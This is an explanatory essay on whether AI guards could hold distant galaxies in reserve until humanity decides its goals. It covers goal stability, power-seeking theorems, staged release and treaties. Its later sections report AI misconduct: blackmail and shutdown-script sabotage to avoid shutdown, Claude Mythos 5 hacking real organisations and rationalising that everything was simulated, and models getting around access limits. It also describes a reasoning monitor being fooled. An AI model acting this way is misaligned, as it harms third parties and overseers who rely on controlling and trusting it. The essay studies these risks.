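Proposals for AIs that act before humanity has settled its goals long predate the current debate about space. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) suggested that some form of "AI Nanny" might be humanity's best route to a Singularity that reflects human values. The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI vastly exceeds human intelligence and transforms the world. His paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) describes an AI only slightly more intelligent than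 humans but with surveillance powers. It would either prevent the Singularity for good or delay it until people understood how to bring it about safely.

A Nanny AI would protect humans' time to think, rather than distant matter. *Nanny AI*, by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, says this delay could last for a set period, until certain conditions were met, or permanently. In the meantime, humans could study their own values and work on a friendlier AI, but the Nanny would decide which technologies they could develop.

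In the popular version, the Nanny is supposed to hand over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. This doesn't fit a reserve, which has to wait for a human decision rather than a date or a better machine. The handover also conflicts with the Nanny's mandate, because somebody has to do the research to build the successor, which is the kind of dangerous technology the Nanny is there to hold back.

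The version of *Nanny AI* on GreaterWrong summarises a more basic objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argued that making a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in making an AI that is friendly in general. The same may be true of a guard, because keeping a galaxy for humans requires judging who is human, what they have decided and whether anyone forced them.

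### Christiano's hypothetical deliberation

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed another way to postpone the question of values. His approach is a form of indirect normativity, which the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Christiano described his proposal as the first precise goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously have terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he didn't think it was an adequate solution to controlling AI.

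*Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano's summary of the idea for the forum LessWrong, describes a mathematical model of a particular person's brain in an imagined environment with an unlimited computer. The person could use the computer to create a pleasant place to live, bring in a community of other simulated people, and think for as long as they liked. At the end, the process outputs a number, which the AI aims to make as high as possible. The AI doesn't have to run the simulation, only reason about what the output would be, much as people can predict that the simulated community would disapprove of torture.

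This design has an advantage in distant galaxies, because a guard that carried the definition could work out the answer even after its galaxy had lost contact with Earth.

But living humans would no longer make the decision. The definition fixes the answer at launch, even though nobody knows the answer yet, and people who later disagreed with the hypothetical deliberation could not overrule it. When a commenter worried that the definition would become outdated as humans changed, Christiano replied that the simulated person could simulate the changed humans too. The commenter answered that the AI would mostly guess the results of those simulations without running them, so its idea of human values could still become outdated.

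Other commenters noticed that an AI that doesn't yet know its goal still knows that more resources will probably help, so it may spend a long time acquiring them before it understands human values. This danger matters especially for a reserve. Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to these debates, thought the AI could probably also infer that it should take over without destroying things. A mandate not to use the galaxies would rule out the worst of this, but the AI might then lack the computing power to work out what it was supposed to do. The simulated people might also be selfish and tell the AI to value them instead of the humans outside.

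### Flexible influence

Christiano's later idea leaves living people in charge. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) considers how humans could avoid losing the long-run future to AIs with other goals. The assumption is that whatever strategy such an AI could use to gain influence, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of "flexible influence". Humans wouldn't have to know what they ultimately wanted, because they could ask their own AI to gather resources and keep humans in control, and choose their goals later.

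The reasoning depends on human holdings growing as fast as the rival AI's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humans start with 90% of all resources and the rival with 10%, and that the rival's holdings grow 1% more per century. After 100 centuries, the ratio of the rival's holdings to theirs will have risen by a factor of 2.7, and the human share will have fallen to 77%. A rival might grow faster because it cares more about the distant future, or because it doesn't have to keep anyone informed.

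In the comments, Wei Dai objected that people make mistakes about what serves their long-term goals, and that an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that overrides them. He added that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that he imagined people asking the AI to make them money and make sure they stayed in control of it, rather than giving detailed instructions such as to start a car company. He generally used "preferences" to mean what people would want after idealised reflection.

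That reply brings back the problem of the mistaken order, because an AI that follows what people would want on reflection may act against what they are telling it now. Christiano thought that an AI that understood people well enough, and knew how far to trust its own judgement, should be right on average if it decided to resist correction. Another commenter, riceissa, objected that reflection is meant to change people's minds, so the people giving the orders would probably be unhappy with the result. Being right on average may be enough when people can talk to the AI every day and have others check its work. But a guard in Andromeda could act on its own interpretation for 5 million years before anyone there learned that Earth disagreed.

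Flexible influence also covers far more than a reserve. An AI trying to gain as much of it as possible may spend resources, make alliances and trade away some galaxies to keep others. Humans would still choose the final ends, but they would have only the holdings left after the AI's bargains to pursue them with. To keep particular galaxies unused, they would have to put those galaxies off limits before the AI started bargaining.

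## Whether an AI would keep to the mandate

Putting a galaxy off limits helps only if the AI respects the limit, perhaps for millions of years and with nobody nearby to check. Finnveden and colleagues think an advanced AI could hold a fixed goal for that long. The main worry, though, is that almost any capable AI would have reasons to use the resources or keep them for itself.

### How a goal could outlast its makers

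Human institutions drift partly because their members die and their successors read the founding documents differently. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could remove both causes. A digital mind doesn't have to age, and its makers can store the whole mind instead of a document that describes what it wants.

Error correction protects the stored copy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the guard's mind takes up 10¹³ bits, and that each stored bit has a one in a million chance of flipping in any year. Once a year the guard compares its copies and goes with the majority. With three copies, about 30 bits a year would still end up wrong, because two copies would sometimes fail in the same place. With eleven copies, six would have to fail together, and the expected number of wrong bits per year is

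462 × (10⁻⁶)⁶ × 10¹³ ≈ 5 × 10⁻²¹,

where 462 is the number of ways to pick six copies out of eleven. Over a billion years, the chance of a single wrong bit is about 5 in a trillion.

But the guard that does the work can't stay frozen, because it has to learn about new rivals and redesign worn-out hardware, and learning might change its goals. To catch such changes, the guard periodically starts a fresh copy of the original system, shows it what has been happening, and asks whether this still serves the goal. If the copy objects, the guard reverts to an earlier version of itself. The copy can also interpret the mandate in situations nobody foresaw.

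The scheme assumes the original had the intended goal, since it would preserve a flawed goal just as well. It also assumes the fresh copy can understand what it is judging, which gets harder as the guard learns things the original never knew. The copy sees only the evidence the guard shows it. Because each copy is the same mind with no memory of earlier reviews, an argument that fools one will probably fool them all.

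### Correcting a mistaken mandate

Anything that stops an AI guard from drifting away from its mandate also stops people from correcting the mandate if it turns out to be bad. The makers could leave a procedure for amending it, but someone could then take control of that procedure.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a mandate contains a serious mistake, which people could fix through an amendment procedure. Suppose also that in each century there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody captures the procedure and rewrites the mandate for their own benefit. The cumulative risk of capture passes 10% after about 10,500 years, and over a million years capture is almost certain. If capture is as bad as the original mistake, the procedure does more good than harm only if the mandate will run for less than about 10,000 years.

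These numbers support a mandate that is easy to change at first and harder later. But a long reflection is supposed to make people wiser as it goes on, so the rules would become harder to change just as people became better at writing them. A narrow mandate helps, because one that leaves out what the galaxies are for has fewer mistakes to fix. It can still be wrong about who decides, or about what the guard may do to a newcomer.

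AI companies already face a small version of this problem. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution, a document that sets out how they should behave. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that it is much too early to make the document hard to amend, since it is "at best a second draft". An AI guard launched with a similar document could accept revisions from Earth only if its makers had built it to do so.

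### Why most goals favour holding on

In 2012 Bostrom argued that AIs with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Whether an AI wants to cure diseases or make paperclips, more resources would help it and being switched off would stop it. It also has reason to keep its present goal, because a future version with another goal would work towards something else. This supports Finnveden and colleagues, because a guard with the right goal would help to protect that goal. But the usefulness of resources is a problem for the reserve, because a guard with any other goal would have a use for the galaxies it was supposed to leave alone.

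Alex Turner and four colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). For example, an AI might be able to shut down, which leads to one final outcome, or carry on, which keeps 99 others within reach. If the value of each outcome is drawn independently at random from the same distribution, each of the hundred is equally likely to be the best, so carrying on is the best choice for 99% of possible goals. Turner and his colleagues proved similar results for a broad class of decision problems in which one choice leads to more options than another. They measure an agent's power in a given state by how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals.

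The usual reply is that developers train an AI towards particular behaviour rather than picking its goals at random, and if the training works, they get one of the 1% of goals that favour stopping. The theorem also concerns agents that choose perfectly, which trained systems don't. Turner later warned against using it to predict how trained systems will behave.

That reply leaves a problem for a reserve, because an AI guard told to keep options open for people whose goals are still unknown has to maximise something very close to Turner's measure of power. Its instructions would then include seeking power, and it could follow them by taking every galaxy in reach. Its makers can reduce this problem by counting only options that humans could bring about by their own decisions, so that refusing a valid order would count as a loss of options. This definition still doesn't limit how much the guard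 takes, so the mandate needs a separate limit.

### Finding reasons to delay

An AI guard that values keeping options open will also be slow to release the resources, because every use of a galaxy rules out others. A Sun-like star burns about one part in 700 million of its hydrogen in a century. If another century of thought might improve the eventual choice by more than that fraction, an AI that weighed the two would wait, and the same comparison would favor waiting again a century later. An aestivating civilization stops waiting when the universe's background temperature reaches its final value, but this guard might have no natural stopping point.

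If only a human decision can trigger release, the guard no longer makes this calculation. It could still stall, because it has to check that the decision is valid and could keep sending questions to Earth. Each answer might take millions of years to arrive. The mandate could require the guard to judge the order only on the evidence that arrives with it, or to raise all its objections at once and accept the reply.

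The makers might instead give the guard a goal that it achieves by handing over the resources. But then it would gain from an early release, so it might press people to decide before they were ready, or it might accept an order with a doubtful signature. Ideally the guard would be indifferent to when the order comes but still be motivated to carry it out. Researchers have worked on this kind of indifference for years, mostly in the simpler case of an AI that should neither resist being switched off nor try to bring it about, but no design is generally accepted as reliable.

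The AI could also influence what humans later decide. Current models sometimes do this on a small scale. Case studies from the summer of 2026 on Anthropic's alignment blog describe models acting against a user's instructions, including by steering a human coworker and shaping an evaluation. Independent advisers are one defence. Another is to restrict what the AI guarding the region may send home, for example to raw measurements and answers to a fixed list of questions. The AI would have little to argue about if the region were empty, and distance would slow any attempt at persuasion. These limits would not apply to a copy of the same AI that people on Earth consulted every day.

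### How current models treat limits

Researchers have not published a test in which a model must hold something valuable for someone else and give it back after a long time. The nearest evidence concerns models that face replacement or shutdown, and models that run into a restriction while working on a task.

In 2025 Anthropic put its model Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company, where it read emails suggesting that someone was about to shut it down. In one run it threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. The Jerusalem Post reports that the model resorted to blackmail or other misconduct in up to 96% of the scenarios. Models from other companies behaved similarly and often disobeyed explicit instructions. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests.

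The same year, the research group Palisade gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them that a script would shut down the computer partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in seven of 100 runs even when Palisade told it to allow the shutdown, and did so far more often without that instruction.

Some of the evidence from 2026 comes from real systems. In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity exercises. Each model had to find a piece of data hidden in a practice network. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

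Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It needed a phone number to register an email address, so it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it found a free email service and uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security vendor's database. This is a small example of instrumental convergence, since the model apparently sought money only because it would have helped with the task.

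Throughout the incident, Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated. When Anthropic reran it from points in the record with clearer signs that the internet was real, it still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", meaning the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

A guard could do the same with an order to release its galaxy. If its task is to keep everyone out, it has a motive to conclude that the order is a forgery or a test. An order from another galaxy will rarely come with unambiguous evidence that it is genuine.

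The incident also gives some support for consulting fresh copies. When Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the same outputs one at a time, without the history of the task, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. But a monitor that read the model's reasoning accepted the claim that the environment was simulated and missed the attack. A fresh copy should therefore look at the raw evidence before it hears the guard's explanation.

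Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models always said first that the environment was simulated, which was true, so it's hard to know what they would do in a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed it had permission. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

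The UK AI Security Institute had similar trouble with Mythos 5 in its own tests, for which the institute had deliberately turned on internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations.

All of these were hacking exercises, run with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Models also work around limits in more ordinary tasks. Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes cases in which Claude reached data that a website had restricted to people with an access token or a paid account. In others, it used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own browsing tool. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the break-ins and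 says they did minimal harm. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) points out that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed, so nobody outside Anthropic can work out a rate.

### From test runs to a million years

In the four break-ins, Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to hide what they did. They overstepped limits because the limits kept them from getting a result. An AI guard with that flaw would be more likely to guard too aggressively, for example by dismantling stars for weapons after a false alarm, than to want the galaxies for itself.

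The break-ins lasted between 10 and 34 hours of active work per run. Nobody can extrapolate from that to a million years, and a future guard would be a different system with different training. The fall from 80% to 30% within a few months shows how quickly the numbers can change. But these numbers come from models whose developers were trying to make them respect limits, and Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

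More testing would help only up to a point. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, a tester can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. Forethought's nightwatchmen would need a failure rate far below one in 10²¹, and showing this with the same confidence would take more than 3 × 10²¹ trials without a failure. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts when it searched its records for similar incidents. Even if every transcript had been a perfect test of a guard and none had contained a failure, this would have shown only that the failure rate was below about six in a billion.

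A reserve could tolerate more failures than that. If losing one galaxy in a thousand is acceptable, about 3,000 trials without a failure would be enough, provided that failures are independent and the trials resemble the real job. The second condition is much harder to meet, because a real release happens once, after a very long wait, with a whole galaxy at stake, and an AI capable of guarding a galaxy could probably tell a test from a real release. Before developers could trust an AI with a region beyond their reach, they would need some way to read its goals from its internal workings, or a mathematical proof about its behaviour.

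### Whether company rules would allow it

The companies that build the leading models publish rules that mostly discourage them from acquiring resources or power. The companies did not write these rules for cosmic resources, but the rules show how far current practice is from what an AI guarding such resources would need.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives the highest priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, including Anthropic's decisions to shut down or retrain a model. The behaviours it asks for include "Not seeking to gain or maintain power in unauthorized ways". The "No other objectives" rule in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) bars models from pursuing goals of their own, including "accumulating compute, data, credentials, or other resources". In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, one of which is "faithfulness to human intent"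 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

A reserve mandate wouldn't necessarily break either company's rule on resources. Both rules restrict what a model does on its own initiative, and an AI guarding the reserve would be collecting galaxies on human instructions. However, the Outer Space Treaty bars governments from appropriating celestial bodies, so it is doubtful that a company or a single state could authorise an AI to do so on its behalf.

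The rules on oversight conflict with a reserve more directly. They have the model accept correction from the company that made it, much as an agent would, but a reserve needs a trustee that can refuse its makers. An AI that followed the constitution would let Anthropic shut it down or retrain it, and whoever controlled Anthropic could then open the reserve. To make the AI refuse, its developers would have to train it to resist them in some circumstances, which they currently try hard to avoid. They could avoid this conflict by giving legitimate oversight to a wider body, such as the keyholders, so that the AI would accept correction only from that body.

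No overseer, whoever it was, could revoke the power of an AI guard in a galaxy that messages from Earth can no longer reach. Anthropic writes in its constitution that giving AIs "irrevocable forms of high-stakes power" calls for extreme caution, and that it wants to avoid such decisions for now wherever possible. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human oversight. A guard out of contact would face more and more of these situations without any human oversight.

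In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public about how much authority people should ever hand over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give authority to superintelligent AI. She also cited earlier remarks in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favoured turning over "life-critical" decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

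*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". By that standard, a company or country that launched guards without asking anyone, to beat its rivals, would be wrong even if the guards worked perfectly.

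Supporters of a reserve don't fall entirely on either side of this dispute. They want humans to make the final choice, as Wang and Altman do, but they would give an AI the power to enforce the wait. People who favour handing more decisions to AI often point to self-driving cars, which they would trust once statistics showed that the cars were safer than human drivers. Those statistics can be gathered because cars make millions of short trips, and a regulator can take a bad model off the road. An AI sent to guard a galaxy would have no comparable record when it left Earth, and by the time anyone learned whether it had released the galaxy as ordered, it would be too late to recall the other guards.

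## Releasing a reserve in stages, or leaving resources unclaimed by agreement

Having an AI guard cosmic resources would be less worrying if less depended on a single handover. The AI could release the resources a little at a time, so that people could learn from each release before the next. Alternatively, the countries able to launch probes could agree that nobody will claim anything yet, so no AI would hold the galaxies.

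### Tranches and tradable claims

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, comes with a detailed plan for staged release. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, so superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project recommends this course, though its authors put the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

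The plans for space are in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team kept these plans out of the main text because they feared that discussing how to auction galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

Under the plan, everyone receives a claim to part of space. The average claim is about one ten-billionth of what probes can reach, or two galaxies by Ord's count. Owners can trade their claims for assets on Earth. The supplement suggests a waiting period before anyone may sell, which it acknowledges is somewhat paternalistic. It also considers distributing the resources in stages: 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on.

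Releasing a reserve in stages limits the damage from a bad rule. If people discover after 150 years that the first two distributions were unfair, they still have 80% left to distribute differently. Releasing a tenth early also loses little option value. In the earlier example of a galaxy with two possible uses, choosing now was worth 70 on average and choosing after learning more was worth 100. Releasing a tenth now and the rest later is worth 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 100 = 97, if nothing is lost in the meantime. That is three points less than holding everything until later, but people who can't wait get something, and everyone else can see how the early release turns out.

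If each wait is ten times as long as the last, the tenth tranche is released after 10 billion years. By then, the expansion of the universe will have put about 83% of the galaxies reachable today beyond the range of anything leaving Earth. If each tranche were a random sample of galaxies, the last owners could reach only about a sixth of their share. Releasing the most distant galaxies first would avoid this loss, provided the last owners' probes were fast enough.

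Someone also has to keep people out of the undistributed resources, and the supplement suggests using the nightwatchmen that Forethought later described in more detail. Nine-tenths of the resources would therefore start out in something much like a reserve, and the same doubts about its guards would apply.

Setting a fixed timetable also requires predicting how quickly people will learn. In the *AI 2040* discussion on the Alignment Forum, a reader noted that the plan relies on superintelligent AI to define torture and slavery precisely. An AI that could do this might soon answer the other big moral questions too, and the delegates could wait for those answers before dividing up space. One of the plan's authors largely agreed, but conceded that making AI this good at philosophy may be very difficult. A millennium is far too long to wait if AI settles these questions within a few years, but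 if it doesn't, the next tranche may fall due before anyone understands them better.

### Galaxies for the rich

A reply on the forum LessWrong that month objected to the tradable claims. In the epilogue, some people buy up other people's galaxies, so the wealth they happen to hold when superintelligence arrives becomes a permanent advantage in space. The critic accepts that even the poorest would be rich by today's standards, but thinks lifespans matter more, and that the poorest would die far sooner than the richest. A thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much negentropy as one, so their owner could keep a mind running about a thousand times as long as someone with one.

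How bad that is depends on whether extra years keep their value after the first trillion or so. The critic's point about incentives doesn't depend on this. People who expect to keep whatever they hold when superintelligence arrives have a reason to take reckless bets beforehand and to fight any safety measure that delays their gains. According to the supplement itself, people who expect bargaining power to determine the division will compete for advantage instead of cooperating to reduce risk. The epilogue's answer is to give 10% of the resources to people who behaved altruistically, but the critic thought people would find ways to game this plan.

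It isn't clear how much the rich could buy. One participant in the Alignment Forum discussion doubted that there was enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority of people. The world's assets are worth roughly $500 trillion, or about $60,000 per person. If nobody sold for less than that, a buyer with $1 trillion could buy out about 16 million people, or 0.2% of humanity.

People sell for much less when they need cash or don't understand what they own. The LessWrong critic compares the plan to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when citizens received shares in state companies and largely sold them cheaply, and a few people gained control within a decade. People in the scenario would have less need to sell, since by 2035 each receives a dividend worth $1.6 million a year. They could still misjudge what a galaxy is worth. A waiting period would give them time to learn its value,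 but only if it also stopped them from signing contracts to sell later.

### Shares that nobody can sell

The critic proposes making the shares inalienable, so that owners can't sell them, pledge them as collateral or lease them for a thousand years. Americans already can't sign away their Social Security benefits, and most countries ban the sale of organs. An obvious objection is that this prevents trades that both sides want. The critic replies that people can't sell themselves into slavery either, even willingly, and that a share of space is likewise a person's own future.

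A ban on sales would be hard to enforce, because an owner could accept payment to use a galaxy as someone else wishes. Secret ballots discourage vote buying because the buyer can't check how anyone voted, but a buyer might well be able to check how an owner uses a galaxy. Nightwatchmen of the kind Forethought describes would even enforce the contract, so the ban would work only if they had orders not to.

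The critic also expects nearly everyone to find some use for their share, if only to mine it and send the output home. That might work for nearby stars, but it would be very wasteful for distant galaxies, since Sandberg and colleagues found that less than a tenth of the matter in the reachable region would survive the journey. Someone who wants to stay on Earth would get almost nothing from a distant galaxy unless they could sell it. Many such galaxies would probably stay unused, which would be bad for their owners but good for anyone who wants to keep them available for later.

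Inalienable shares also don't prevent owners from locking in their own beliefs. In the Alignment Forum discussion, one participant worried about handing large parts of the universe to religious or secular fanatics. Another replied that creeds rarely stay the same for more than a few hundred years. A third pointed out that AI could change this, because a believer could tell an assistant to keep them faithful forever, and others would copy the practice to prove their loyalty. The scenario's rules against slavery and torture wouldn't prevent this. Staged release would limit the harm if later tranches went to people who hadn't bound themselves so.

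### Allocating space shell by shell

The critic also proposes leaving most of space unallocated. People would divide up everything within 1,000 light years now, then assign each further 1,000-light-year shell through a later competition or civic process. Anyone who did badly in one round would have another chance, and people could fix faulty rules between rounds.

Shells of equal thickness contain very different amounts of matter. The first holds about 10 million stars, and about 75 more cover the rest of the Milky Way. Beyond those, there is little except small satellite galaxies until Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. If people allocated one shell every century, more than 200,000 years would pass between allocating the last of the Milky Way and the first of Andromeda. Near the edge of the reachable universe, each shell would contain about 3,600 galaxies.

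The sequence is also backwards, because the galaxies that recede out of reach first would be released last. At one shell per century, those 15 billion light years away would be released after 1.5 billion years. A release order sent from Earth then could still reach them, leaving about 100 million years before the last possible departure, but it would take more than 80 billion years to arrive. Releasing equal numbers of galaxies in each round, starting with the most distant, would solve both problems.

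Every new round also raises the question of who may take part. One commenter objected that people could win by cloning themselves, or by having many children and secretly shaping them to share their parents' aims. The critic answered that the rules could treat all clones of a person as one participant, and that forcing children to adopt their parents' aims would violate the universal rights in the epilogue.

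That answer covers exact copies, but it works less well against copies with small changes, or against large families whose children freely agree with their parents. A stronger rule would give each person alive at the start one share and let their descendants divide it. If someone made a million copies, each would get a millionth of a share, so nobody would gain by copying. But an only child would inherit more than someone with nine siblings, and after a few centuries this could produce the kind of inherited inequality the critic wanted to prevent. The critic also admits that people who had enhanced themselves with earlier winnings would have an advantage in later rounds, and that the rules would need to correct for it.

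### An agreement to claim nothing yet

In an August 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests holding back from space altogether for a while. His concern starts inside the solar system, where the Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A country or company with a temporary lead in technology could grab most of that energy and outgrow all the others without fighting anyone, which would make its lead permanent.

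Governments could ban large claims or require international approval for them. MacAskill suggests that any new space law could require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims resources there. Another version would allow such travel only if inspectors had verified that its purpose was scientific. Some restrictions could stay dormant until needed, for example until an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI) had begun or the space economy had reached 1% of the size of the Earth's.

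He thinks such a clause might meet little resistance, because governments don't take rapid space expansion seriously. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* likewise recommends working on rules that will matter more in the long term, such as rules for allocating property in advance. Agreement should be easier while nobody knows who would win a race. But a government that accepted a clause because it seemed irrelevant could drop it once it became burdensome.

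Current policy is moving away from such restraint. Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) describes a long American push to deregulate outer space, which helped SpaceX dominate Earth orbit. When the company went public in June 2026, Elon Musk announced plans for 100,000 satellites.

If an agreement did hold, it would have a large advantage over a reserve, because people could change their minds without contacting a guard in another galaxy. Waiting would also lose few galaxies, because they recede out of reach so slowly. Restraint on Earth would not stop aliens from taking the galaxies, but if the model by Hanson and his colleagues is right, waiting a few centuries would add little to that risk.

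### Why a country might cheat

*The most important thing we'll ever do* warns that whoever gets to space first will control vast resources. Those resources are the reason someone would break an agreement to leave them unclaimed. According to *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a one-year head start in self-replicating industry would be decisive, so no group with the technology would willingly wait a year. If industry doubled every month, a country that started a year early would have 4,096 times as much of it as its rival when the rival began.

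MacAskill is more hopeful. He thinks the United States and China could keep to limits on AI and power generation because they would face the same choice repeatedly, and each would soon find out if the other cheated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country gains 3 a year while both keep to the limits. A country that cheats gets 5 in the first year and 1 a year after that, because its rival retaliates. Compared with keeping to the limits, it gains 2 once and then loses 2 every year, so cheating is worthwhile only if the country cares very little about the future.

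This works only if the rival can still retaliate. A country that secretly grew 4,096 times as large would keep its 5 a year indefinitely. If inspectors caught it after one month, it would be only twice as large, and the rival could still catch up or impose penalties. How long inspectors have therefore depends on how fast the industry doubles.

A head start matters much less for probes to distant galaxies. Over a billion light years, a probe at 99.1% of light speed arrives about a million years before one that leaves at the same time at 99%. A country that discovered an illegal launch a century late could still reach the far galaxies first if it could build slightly faster probes. That threat might deter a cheat, but carrying it out would start the wasteful race that the agreement was meant to prevent. The cheat would also keep the nearest stars, where a century's lead is hard to overcome.

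MacAskill adds that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. Most people would agree, because 80% would already be more than they could use. Someone who wanted to fill as many galaxies as possible, and valued the last galaxy as much as the first, would be indifferent between the two.

### What inspectors would have to find

A Dyson swarm could power the launch to each galaxy in about 16 microseconds, on Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for probes that brake with fission rockets. Each launch would take 2 × 10²¹ joules, roughly what humanity now uses in three years. Nobody could secretly gather that much energy today, but the operators of a Dyson swarm could launch a probe without anyone noticing the missing power. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor the construction of the swarm and every launcher connected to it.

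A cheat could also start by sending a slow probe to a nearby star. At a tenth of light speed, a 30-gram payload has about 1.4 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, which a large nuclear reactor produces in under four hours. Braking fuel would add to the energy needed, but the launch would still be far easier to hide. The probe would reach Alpha Centauri in about 44 years. If it then built a swarm as quickly as Armstrong and Sandberg think machines could at Mercury, it could be launching probes to other galaxies 75 years after leaving Earth, with no inspectors present.

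This makes MacAskill's exception for science hard to police. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, has a mass of more than 700 kilograms, enough for over 20,000 such payloads. Inspectors would have to check that nothing on board could copy itself, because they couldn't judge a craft by its size or stated mission.

The AI Futures Project's plan for verifying the deal on AI has more room for error than space launch inspections would. Astral Codex Ten explains that the two countries would trace about 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centres open to each other's auditors. The project calculates that a secret programme using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Launch inspectors couldn't accept a similar gap, because a single self-replicating probe might be enough.

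The plan for AI also tries to make progress reversible. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States and China might build their new data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each side could destroy the other's without bloodshed if the deal collapsed. A space agreement could similarly place launchers and solar collectors within reach of rivals, but this approach would not work for a fast probe that had already left.

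### Commitments that expire

AI could enforce a bad rule indefinitely, so MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people reauthorise them after a set period, such as 20 years. The period could also be measured in computation, so that the review would come sooner if AI sped everything up. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who told James Madison that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living.

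A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements. Talks on permanent agreements started after five years, and the permanent agreements took effect four years later. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

For space, a lot depends on what happens when an agreement lapses. If everyone is then free to claim galaxies, countries will spend the last few years preparing to launch, and may launch early because they expect others to. If the ban on launching continues until all parties approve a replacement, any one of them can block settlement forever. It might be better to let the rules for dividing resources expire but keep the ban in force until a large majority votes to replace it.

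A distant guard could also have a built-in expiry date. The expiry would take effect even if Earth could no longer send a message, but in that case people would be unable to postpone it.

### Whether human claims would survive superintelligence

Plans for dividing up space assume that someone will honour the division. In *On Owning Galaxies* (January 2026), Simon Lermen argues that a superintelligent AI probably wouldn't. Property rights depend on the power of the owner or the state, and such an AI would be more powerful than either. The Aztecs were rich, but that didn't stop the Spanish from taking their gold. Even an AI that formally respected human property could persuade people to sign it away. If there were many AIs, they might respect one another's property but not humans' property. And an AI that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth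 happened to exist when it was built.

*Dos Capital* raises a related doubt about forecasts in which wise investors end up owning galaxies. These forecasts depend on the unstated assumption that everyone will respect private property indefinitely, however much one person owns.

Scott Alexander replied to Lermen that nobody gets anything if the AI is misaligned, but that an aligned AI might simply follow its developer's published rules. Those rules would probably resemble instructions to a good remote worker, such as "serve users" and "obey national law". He expected the people in charge to be mostly rich and to have little time to redesign society, so money and property could survive. He thought a chief executive would need too many people's help to change the rules secretly. Other commenters answered that current models already break their rules by cheating on programming tasks, and that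 a company could change the rules at the last moment.

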